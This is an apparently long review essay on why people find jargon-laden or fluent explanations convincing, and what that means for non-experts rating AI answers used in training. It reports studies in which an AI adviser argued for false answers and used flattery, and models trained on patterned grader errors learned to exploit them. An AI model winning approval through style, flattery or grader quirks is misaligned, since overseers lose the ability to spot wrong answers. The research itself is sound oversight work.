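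Väth and colleagues had also expected experts to be better at telling good explanations from bad ones, but found no clear evidence of this. Some experienced academics gave the bad explanations two or three points out of three. Expertise seems to have made people less impressed by irrelevant neuroscience, but not noticeably better at spotting circular explanations. The expertise scale combined general education with neuroscience training, so the study cannot show which of the two made the difference.

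Even non-experts don't always show this effect. Between 2008 and 2022, Väth and colleagues also tested the item in the table on 887 biology and biochemistry students, each of whom rated one version. The students gave the highest ratings to the good explanation without the brain scans, and adding the scans made it less satisfying. The study used only one item and its results varied a lot from year to year, but they suggest that irrelevant technical content can lower the ratings of an already good explanation.

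### Why does jargon help some explanations and hurt others?

These results would fit with Oppenheimer's if technical content works as a credential cue only when the text stays easy to read. The sentence about brain scans makes the explanation look scientific and leaves the rest as readable as before. Oppenheimer's complex words replaced simpler ones, which made the essay harder to read. If this is right, jargon should make an explanation more convincing when it is added to the text, but not when it replaces ordinary words.

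Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, varied both the completeness of explanations and their use of jargon as part of nine experiments with 6,698 people. One topic was why some sweets give off light when crushed. A circular explanation was that crushing the sweet can result in visible light. A complete one gave the steps: crushing hard sugar builds up static electricity, which discharges energy that the sweet absorbs and gives off again as light. A minimal explanation fell between the two. The jargon included "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves".

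The table shows the change in average ratings due to jargon, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish from zero.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon substituted | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02* | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
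| Complete | −0.08* | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Adding jargon worked better than substituting it, as the credential account predicts. But substituted jargon also made circular explanations more satisfying, even though people found them harder to understand, so the effect doesn't require text that is easy to read. Cruz and Lombrozo also asked how expert the source seemed. Jargon made the source seem more expert in both circular and complete explanations but raised satisfaction only for the circular ones, so an impression of expertise can't be the whole reason.

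Cruz and Lombrozo propose that jargon makes circular explanations more satisfying because readers assume it fills a gap. Laypeople can often tell that a circular explanation is missing something, but when an unfamiliar term appears where the reason should be, they take it to be the reason. A complete explanation has no obvious gap, so jargon only makes it harder to follow. In line with this, people saw fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and this statistically accounted for a little over half of the jargon's effect on satisfaction. The jargon lost some of its appeal when people had to answer a question that the circular explanation could not help with.

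Jargon can make circular explanations more satisfying even when it means nothing. Cruz and Lombrozo still found this effect when they replaced "hydrolysis" in an explanation about food waste with "dryholysis", an invented word that could not have taught readers anything.

This helps explain Oppenheimer's results. An applicant's essay isn't missing a scientific cause that a long word could supply, so the word only makes the essay harder to read, as does jargon that replaces plain words in a complete explanation. But this doesn't explain why jargon made Cruz and Lombrozo's sources seem more expert while complex wording made Oppenheimer's authors seem less intelligent. Perhaps readers associate technical terms with a body of knowledge and needlessly long everyday words with showing off, though this is a guess based on separate experiments with different texts and questions.

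The gap account predicts that jargon will help an AI answer most when the answer asserts something without explaining it. The wrong answer to the virus question gave a full derivation, so its technical terms might make it sound more expert without making it more satisfying. Jargon would help more in a shorter answer that put the probability at 97.6% "because of the test's positive likelihood ratio", since a layperson could mistake the term for the missing reason. But the experiments did not test whether jargon makes people approve a false conclusion, because their bad explanations were circular accounts of findings presented as real.

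### Meaningless mathematics and the Dr. Fox lecture

The effect extends beyond neuroscience. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) describes an earlier study covering six sciences. People preferred explanations that included irrelevant language from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological finding. This preference was somewhat stronger for neuroscience in explanations of psychological findings. One interpretation is that people expect good explanations to refer to smaller parts or more fundamental processes, as good explanations often do.

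Mathematics can have a similar effect. Weisberg and colleagues also report that Eriksson (2012) added meaningless mathematics to biology and social science abstracts, and that this raised participants' ratings of them. An abstract leaves out most of a study's details, so readers may have assumed that the mathematics stood for work described in the full paper. AI answers usually have no fuller version, so raters can't assume this as easily, but they may still take a formula they can't follow as a sign of careful work.

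A lecture from the early 1970s is often cited as proof that experts can be fooled too. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) hired an actor, introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". They had coached him to use double-talk, invented words and contradictory statements, all delivered with warmth and humour. The 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, educators and other professionals in his three audiences gave him overwhelmingly positive evaluations.

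This is a weak experiment. Nobody gave a sensible lecture for comparison, the questionnaire offered only yes-or-no answers, and the researchers didn't measure what the audiences had learned. The audiences encountered the actor's credentials, jargon, jokes and manner together, so any of them could have caused the approval. The audiences were experts, but not in game theory, the subject of the lecture.

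Peer and Babad repeated the study in 2014 with a more detailed questionnaire, and removed the part of the recording that described the lecturer's credentials. People still enjoyed the lecture, but they said they had not learned anything new. This suggests the original questionnaire may not have separated enjoyment from approval of the content. The same problem could arise with AI answers if raters give one score for both accuracy and style.

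### When simple writing makes readers overconfident

Plain language is easier to check than jargon, but it can also make people too sure that they are able to check it. Scharrer and colleagues (2016) had laypeople read popular science articles or articles with more scientific detail. Readers of the popular articles were more confident in their judgement of the science and more willing to override experts, which the researchers call the easiness effect. They suggest that popular articles compress the science and present it as certain, while scientific papers present it more in terms of probability.

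A wrong answer in plain language could therefore win approval without sounding expert. In reply to the virus question, a model might write: "The test gives a false alarm for only 2 in 100 healthy people, so if yours is positive, there's a 98% chance you have the virus." Like the technical answer, this one ignores how rare the virus is, but a layperson can follow every word and may see no need for help. When Scharrer and colleagues warned readers that a topic was complex and controversial, the easiness effect shrank but did not disappear.

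## When is deferring to an apparent expert reasonable?

The readers who felt ready to overrule experts after an easy article would often have done better to defer. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that nobody can avoid relying on experts. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself, and although he could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, he could not do so for all of them. Scientists rely on experts too. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

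Hardwig argues that people who insist on thinking everything through for themselves will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A layperson may raise an objection, he says, but should let the expert judge whether it is a good one. He makes an exception for experts who are lying or have a stake in the outcome. A suspicion of either matters more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument instead.

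Hardwig's case for deferring to experts holds only if the layperson has good reasons to think that the expert has done the work that would supply the evidence. A chain of people trusting one another must also end with someone who has that evidence. Hardwig concedes that when the best experts disagree, a layperson can only suspend belief or choose on some non-rational basis.

### Two experts who disagree

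Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He imagines a novice who hears two self-proclaimed experts give incompatible answers and doesn't trust their own judgment in the field enough to choose between them. A rater comparing two technical answers is in much the same position. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

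A novice usually can't tell whether the premises of an argument are true or how well they support its conclusion, but may notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other never manages to. Goldman accepts this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters can produce them without knowing more. He also cites Scott Brewer's warning that a speaker's demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it.

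Agreement from other experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. A thousand followers who believe whatever their guru believes add nothing to his word. Goldman argues that one expert's belief supports a claim if the expert is more likely to hold that belief when the claim is true than when it is false. A second expert's agreement adds support only if the second is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Someone who goes along with the first expert 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, adds nothing. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider the basics of the field.

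An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

A track record may be the best evidence of expertise. Most people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether one happens. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the person knows something about it.

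### Which evidence survives when the expert is an AI model?

Credentials, interests and track records are evidence about the speaker, so they can help a rater decide how far to trust a model in general, but not which of two answers from that model is better.

A model's track record is the best guide to whether it can be trusted in general. Developers and outside testers can measure how often it is right on questions with known answers, although people may not use that record well. Credentials mostly don't carry over from human experts to models. No institution has certified the expertise a model claims, and its exam results are part of its track record. Its developer also profits from satisfied users, which is a reason for caution about every answer.

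A rater can ask a second model whether it agrees, but its agreement may be weak evidence because models learn from overlapping text, often by similar methods, and so may make the same mistakes. A textbook or a specialist who worked on the problem separately is a better test.

The rater is left with the arguments, and can still check the parts that need no expertise, such as simple arithmetic. But two answers written separately contain no rebuttals of each other, so the rater can't see which one would survive the other's objections. The rater can still easily see polish, but Goldman does not consider it a true indicator of expertise. If developers train models on votes that reward polish, they create something like the market for demeanour that Brewer warned about.

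Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing!*, doubts that novices can use Goldman's evidence well even with human experts. To judge whether scientists agree independently, for example, a novice must know how much researchers in that field ought to rely on one another, and learning that takes expertise. Track records are also harder to interpret than they look. If new brake pads work, that shows the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Levy concludes that people use these criteria mainly to extend trust they already have, such as from a university to its graduates. The criteria are little help to someone who already trusts the wrong institutions.

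This objection is strongest for long public disputes, where both sides have credentials and accuse each other of bias. It is weaker for questions with settled answers, though a rater who consults a model's test scores still has to trust whoever wrote the answer key. Levy mentions ChatGPT as a system whose success laypeople can easily observe, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all when it breaks down. But laypeople who watch for such breakdowns would miss a fluent wrong answer, which is the failure that matters most here.

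### When does an expert style carry information?

Even if most right answers have an expert style, the style is evidence that an answer is right only if wrong answers have it less often. Suppose a rater sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when models start using the style for nearly every answer.

| | Right answers with the style | Wrong answers with the style | Share of styled answers that are right |
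|---|---|---|---|
| Style follows knowledge | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Style is nearly universal | 98 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 98 of 193, or about 51% |

For someone who can't check the answer, trusting the style is reasonable in the first case but barely better than chance in the second. The models are right as often as before, but a rater who still trusts styled answers at the old rate is far too confident. Only 2 of the 7 plain answers are right, so a plain answer is still a warning sign, but plain answers are now too rare for the warning to be much use.

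Among people, fluency probably indicates expertise more often than not, because someone who talks fluently like an epidemiologist has usually spent years learning epidemiology. A model can use the same vocabulary whether or not it has solved the problem. How well a real model's fluency predicts its correctness has to be measured.

### What a user wants and what an overseer needs

A user wants the right answer, while an overseer needs to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the developer will use the overseer's verdicts to evaluate or train the model. The same person may therefore need to behave differently in each role.

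In a second invented example, a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right. One rater defers and approves them all. Another checks each answer and judges it correctly 65% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. The fractions in the table are averages.

| | Deference | Checking with 65% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 90 | 58.5 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 31.5 |
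| Wrong answers approved | 10 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 6.5 |
| Correct verdicts | 90 | 65 |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 90% | 94% |

A user should defer here, because following their own verdicts would work better only if they judged more than 90% of the answers correctly. Even an answer that the 65% checker rejects is probably right, since 31.5 of the 38 rejected answers (83%) are. This depends on the model being much more reliable than the user. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who engaged with the reasoning.

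An overseer who defers because the model is usually right will approve every answer, including all the wrong ones, for a false positive rate of 100%. Like the guru's follower in Goldman's example, this overseer agrees just as often when the model is wrong as when it is right, so the developer can't use the votes to identify wrong answers. An overseer who checks answers poorly makes many more mistakes than one who defers, but catches 6.5 of the 10 errors. A person could therefore reasonably believe an answer because the model is usually right, and still vote against it because it failed their own check.

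Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rate or Fate?* why such imperfect votes can be enough for training. They analyse a method in which a model writes several answers to the same request and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If a rater approves every answer, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from them.

In their analysis, the direction of training depends on the approval rate for right answers minus the approval rate for wrong ones. This difference is 65 − 35 = 30 percentage points for the 65% checker and 100 − 100 = 0 for the deferring rater. Any positive difference eventually moves the model towards right answers, though more slowly when it is smaller, while a negative difference moves it towards wrong ones. Rad and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a small model to write Python programs with simulated grading errors.

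Their result assumes that the errors are random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors that follow a pattern. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an automatic grader they had altered to make mistakes. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly affected the final result. When the grader approved every answer containing the word "Certainly", the models stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the models learned to write code followed by an arbitrary number, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

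Human raters are less crude than that grader, and these triggers were artificial, but raters who rely on style also make errors that follow a pattern. In the first invented example, a rater who approves every styled answer starts with a difference of 80 − 20 = 60 points, twice that of the 65% checker. Once nearly every answer has the style, the difference falls to 98 − 95 = 3 points. The 65% checker is therefore useful to the developer only as long as their mistakes don't depend on something the model can learn to produce.

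### The case for deferring to a model that knows more

Current models often have more medical, legal or mathematical knowledge than the people rating them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out an argument from track records that applies to such cases. If a source is reliably better than you at reaching the truth, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing in your weaker judgement would make you less accurate. The user in the second example has this reason to accept an answer that fails their own check.

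The argument for deferring has some force for overseers too, because checking can do harm. Raters who share the common mistake about the virus test would reject the correct answer of 2% and approve the wrong answer of 97.6%, and training on their votes would teach the model their misconception. Votes from raters who deferred would at least do no harm. A weak checker helps only if they approve right answers more often than wrong ones, and a non-expert may not know on which questions they do.

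Lange proposes that people defer by default to AI systems with a proven advantage, without giving up their own reasons entirely. He would have them withhold deference when the question is outside the field where the system has proved reliable, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when an equally reliable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence that the system probably didn't consider. He also argues that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can alert people to a human expert's mistakes. Current chatbots can express doubt, but training on approval could change when they do so.

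Lange's rule suits a user deciding what to believe, but it helps an overseer less, because a model's overall record doesn't show which of its answers are wrong. If two answers from the same model conflict, deferring to the model can't settle which is right. A rater who still wants to defer may then choose the answer that sounds more expert, and so trust its style instead of the model's record.

A model's track record depends on checking, because someone has to establish the right answers before anyone can count how many the model got right. No such record exists for questions that nobody has yet been able to answer, and success on easier questions may not carry over to them.

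Hardwig's condition that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence also applies here. If raters approve answers because they trust the model, and the model learns from their approval, the chain is circular. An answer key, a program that someone has run, or a specialist who has worked through the problem can break the circle by providing evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the model.

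## Can people tell when an AI's explanation is wrong?

People may keep trusting an AI adviser that is always wrong if they get no outside evidence about its answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that people in a trial run got only 47% right, about the same as guessing.

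Participants then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for in each chat and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four chats, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth chat, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched.

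In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each chat. The fifth chat was about a question they felt unsure of. An adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of them to switch, one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. Jones and colleagues estimated that 40% would have switched by chance, because the students were so unsure. The second experiment gave 128 students no feedback, and the three figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right.

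The third experiment tested whether people would also give up an answer they felt sure of. For each of 420 students, the researchers picked a last question that the student had already answered correctly. The students' average confidence in those answers was 95%. The adviser then argued for the wrong answer. Some students chatted with the adviser as before, while others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

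| | Chat, adviser always right before | Chat, adviser always wrong before | Hint, always right before | Hint, always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% | 25% | 6% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students followed the adviser with the good record far more often than the one with the bad record. Without feedback, they followed the one with the bad record slightly more often, though that difference could easily be chance. The 67% is not reassuring, because the adviser was wrong on this question regardless of its record. Feedback had taught the students how far to trust the adviser in general, but not how to recognise a bad argument.

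In the first two experiments, most participants probably lacked the knowledge to check what the adviser told them. In the third, they had the right answer but may not have known why it was right. They also had little motive to check, since nobody paid them for accuracy, and few ways to do so, since the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. However, the instructions did warn them that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically.

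Some participants noticed the errors and still followed the advice. In the first experiment, students rated the adviser that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them switched to its answer. In the second, students who received no feedback correctly thought the adviser with the perfect record made fewer mistakes than the others, but they relied on all the advisers equally. Asking raters how much they trust a model is therefore a poor way to find out how much they defer to it.

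### Does the truth have an advantage?

A true claim might be easier to defend than a false one, which would protect people even without feedback. Jones and colleagues combined all the chats in which the adviser's record could not have affected the result. The AI persuaded people to switch 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood.

Most of this difference came from people who already felt sure. The researchers estimate that the truth had an advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, and about 17 points among people who were 90% confident. This was mainly because people who were confident and right were hard to talk out of their answers. But 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A non-expert overseer who knows that a question is beyond them is more like the unsure participants,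 for whom the truth had almost no advantage.

The advantage also seems to depend on hearing the reasons. During the first four rounds of the third experiment, students without feedback switched in 81% of chats where the adviser argued for the truth and in 48% where it argued for a falsehood. When the adviser gave only hints without reasons, the figures were 25% and 32%. In a conversation, people can ask questions and compare the adviser's claims with what they know. Raters often have only a finished answer to read, so they may benefit less. Another possible explanation is that the model argues better for the answer it would have given anyway, which would not help people when the model is mistaken.

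Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but they were no harder to persuade. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. But few participants called themselves advanced in any of these subjects, so we can learn little about real experts from this result.

### AI advisers and human advisers

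In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and paired them with either GPT-5 or another participant. Both kinds of adviser had to argue for an assigned answer, and everyone who received advice got feedback. Across all the chats, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. Even in the first chat, before advisers had any track record, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human adviser.

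Participants didn't know in advance whether their adviser was human. Afterwards, 94% of those who had talked to the AI guessed correctly, while those who had talked to a person did no better than chance. Among those with a human adviser, what they guessed made no clear difference to how often they switched (47% or 51%). The AI's advantage therefore probably came more from what it wrote than from its reputation. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, while they did in 13%.

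Some of that advantage was deserved, because human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations when defending a true answer, compared with about 5% for the AI. But people were better at resisting a human who was wrong. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with the truth and 33% with a falsehood, while the AI succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The difference between the AI's two success rates was not quite statistically significant, and the fact that it was smaller than the human advisers' difference could be chance. The human advisers were laypeople, so the experiment does not compare AI with qualified specialists.

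The AI rarely cited credentials, with appeals to authority appearing in 6% of the conversations across all four experiments. These appeals were linked with less success, but the link disappeared when the researchers accounted for other tactics. Flattery was the tactic most consistently linked with success. These are correlations, but they suggest that an adviser can win deference without naming a degree or an institution.

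### Do explanations expose mistakes?

The AI in these experiments was trying to persuade people of assigned answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied more ordinary mistakes, using the AI model DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong.

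One group of 25 people saw only the answers. A second group also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates while working towards an answer. A third saw a summary of the trace, which is what many commercial systems show their users. A fourth saw an explanation that another model wrote afterwards to defend the answer, and a fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

Palod and colleagues measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Half of all the answers were wrong, so guessing would give a false trust rate of about 50%. The column "Wrong answers accepted" gives the false positive rate.

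| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Defence written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

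Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and after-the-fact defences persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation at all, which the researchers attribute to how little information those people had. The defence made people about 14 points more likely to accept right answers and 4 points more likely to accept wrong ones. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points may be noise.

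The clearer finding is that people judged badly whatever they saw. They accepted around half of the wrong answers and gave correct verdicts 54% to 60% of the time. The participants had finished high school and knew some basic science, but most could not have solved these problems. Unless they used outside tools, they had only the text itself to go on. They earned 25 cents for each correct verdict on top of a $3 fee, but this incentive evidently did not make up for what they didn't know.

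Whether an explanation felt helpful was also a poor guide to how well people judged the answer. When people said a reasoning trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their verdicts were correct. When they said the trace had not helped, they accepted 35.6% of answers, and 66.7% of their verdicts were correct.

People who can solve a problem themselves may not need an AI's explanation to judge its answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave competition mathematics problems with AI answers to 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The explanations brought no visible benefit, though the study was too small to show that they do harm. Zhu and colleagues then used AI raters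 to compare seven models, and found that explanations from the more accurate models tended to be less useful for catching wrong answers. The AI raters agreed only moderately with the students, so this finding may not hold for people.

Explanations sometimes help people catch mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When people saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and they avoided its mistake 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. When they also saw the AI's explanation, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Explanations by human experts helped less.

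The LSAT tests reasoning about material given in the question, so a careful reader can check the AI's explanation against that material. Most people can't check an explanation that depends on university-level physics this way. This may be why explanations helped more on the LSAT, though no experiment has compared the two kinds of question directly. Even on the LSAT, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested tools for verifying AI answers and found that people were worse at detecting errors when they were shown an explanation written by a second AI.

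### Which errors do people notice?

Researchers can plant an error in an explanation to see whether people find it. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did this with moral judgements. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a situation, an AI model's reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail that was not in the picture or the description. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

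The table shows how many people reported an error. A verdict counts as right if it matches the moral judgment that human annotators had made about the situation.

| Reasoning | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People reported errors far more often when the verdict was wrong, even if the reasoning was sound. But a contradiction in the reasoning raised the rate by about the same amount whether the verdict was right (from 4% to 55%) or wrong (from 27% to 82%). A wrong verdict seems mainly to have made people readier to say there was an error, whether or not they had found one. This makes a wrong answer with a believable conclusion especially hard to catch, because readers have no reason to look closely at the steps.

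Trust was strongly correlated with agreement with the verdict (0.82). People who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much as people who read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 out of 7), while those who reported an error trusted it less (1.99). Park and colleagues did not control who noticed the errors, so we can't tell from these figures whether finding an error lowered trust or distrust led people to look for one.

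The researchers also varied the tone, adding words such as "definitely" and "obvious" to some versions of the reasoning and "might" and "perhaps" to others. People reported errors in 40.5% of the confident versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the tentative ones. These averages include reasoning that was sound, so confident wording may have prevented some false alarms as well as some correct reports of errors. Tone did not affect how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

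Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. Readers can point to a contradiction in the text, but they can notice a missing step only if they already know what should be there, such as the prevalence figure in the virus question. Some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, which would not be a failure of judgement. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common error in unaltered reasoning from six AI models.

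These participants didn't need specialist knowledge, and they could use the picture and description to check for contradictions and invented details. Their incentive to check was weaker, since they were paid the same whatever they answered. The researchers asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error, yet about a third of them still missed these problems. People asked only which answer is better might miss more.

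### Can laypeople judge medical answers?

In medicine, the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions that people had asked doctors on a health website and had GPT-3, a model now several generations old, answer them too. Four physicians graded the AI answers, and 44% counted as low-accuracy, meaning that most of the physicians' verdicts on the answer were "maybe" or worse.

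One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air through a tube. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A layperson could not tell from this reply that it overlooked the usual cause, and its cautious wording could even make it sound responsible.

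In the main experiment, 96 online participants each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. If every low-accuracy answer counts as wrong, the false positive rate was 87%. Approval was only 8 points higher for the high-accuracy AI answers than for the low-accuracy ones. Participants also found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' answers, some of which contained typing errors and broken sentences. This fits the research on fluency, but the experiment didn't vary readability separately.

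The accuracy labels are a weak point because some of the low ones may reflect prejudice against AI. Three of the physicians who had graded the AI answers later graded the doctors' answers, knowing who wrote each one, and scored the AI lower. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. An answer that received three "maybes" is therefore not necessarily wrong.

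Participants in this experiment had no medical training, did not have their own health at stake, and could judge only from the text. Patients would have more reason to check and could seek a second opinion.

Laypeople did much better in a later study. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 pieces of chatbot advice on chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Between 62% and 87% of participants agreed that each of the ten accurate pieces was accurate. The share who thought an inaccurate piece was accurate ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for the headache. On average, participants judged 75% of the accurate advice and 23% of the inaccurate advice to be accurate, a difference of 52 points, compared with 8 in the study by Shekar and colleagues.

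The two studies used very different mistakes. GPT-3's errors arose naturally in its answers to questions, some of them highly specific. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI system to write deliberately inaccurate advice about familiar symptoms, which probably made the mistakes easier to spot. Many adults know something about heartburn and fever, so these participants had more of the knowledge they needed, but they too had no personal stake and could check the advice only by reading it. Even so, 27% accepted inaccurate advice about chest pain, where a mistake could be fatal. Denecke and Gabarron judged the accuracy of the advice themselves, without asking a clinician.

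Tone made little difference to how people judged this advice. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that tone affected whether people reported errors but not how much they trusted the system. However, the medical study did not vary tone independently of accuracy, so it could easily have missed an effect.

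Researchers do not always ask laypeople whether an AI's answer is right. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians scored AI medical answers for accuracy, while ten laypeople rated the same answers only on how understandable, trustworthy and actionable they were.

### Suspicion of AI and belief in what it writes

People don't always favour AI. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that people should stay afraid of snakes because the tradition has saved lives. Everyone read comments from the same pool, all written by humans with AI help, but the researchers told different groups that the author was a human, an AI, a human with AI help or an AI with human help. They told a fifth group nothing about the author.

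| Stated author | Average logic rating of fallacies |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI help | 3.37 |
| AI with human help | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| Not stated | 2.40 |

The labels did not change how people rated the sound comments, but people rated the fallacies as much more logical when the label named a human author. The AI label gave almost the same result as no label, so people had not marked comments down for coming from AI. They seem to have been too generous to comments they believed a person had written. The groups who saw a human label also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, which suggests they read less carefully.

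Participants could check for fallacies, because finding one doesn't require looking up facts and the researchers had briefly explained what fallacies are. People in the groups without a human label could tell the difference. The flat payment gave participants little motive to check, and a human label may have reduced that motive further.

Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three language models, and the labels had no consistent effect on their ratings. On average, GPT-5.2 rated fallacies 2.68 and sound comments 3.38, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 2.35 and 3.59, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 2.19 and 2.85. People rated sound comments 3.84 on average, and they rated fallacies about 1.3 points lower when they thought an AI was the author. That gap is roughly the same as Gemini's and larger than those of the other two models. People were more lenient towards hasty generalisations,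 while the models were more lenient towards appeals to nature or tradition.

These results can be reconciled with those of Jones and colleagues, whose participants gave in to an AI more often than to a person. Nahar and colleagues kept the text the same and changed the stated author, while Jones and colleagues left the author unstated and compared advisers who wrote very different text. People can give extra credit to a human author and still find an AI more convincing because it writes longer and better-informed arguments. Similarly, participants in the medical study by Shekar and colleagues trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when a label credited them to a doctor, but they also readily approved unlabeled AI answers.

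The tasks also differed in what people could check. A short comment with a simple fallacy contains everything a reader needs to reject it, so a slightly suspicious reader can act on that suspicion. Someone who doubts an AI's account of a physics problem may have no alternative explanation. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers warned people about AI as a source of information. The warning lowered their general trust in AI, but specific false claims from an AI influenced their reasoning as much as before.

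## Which features of an answer win people's votes?

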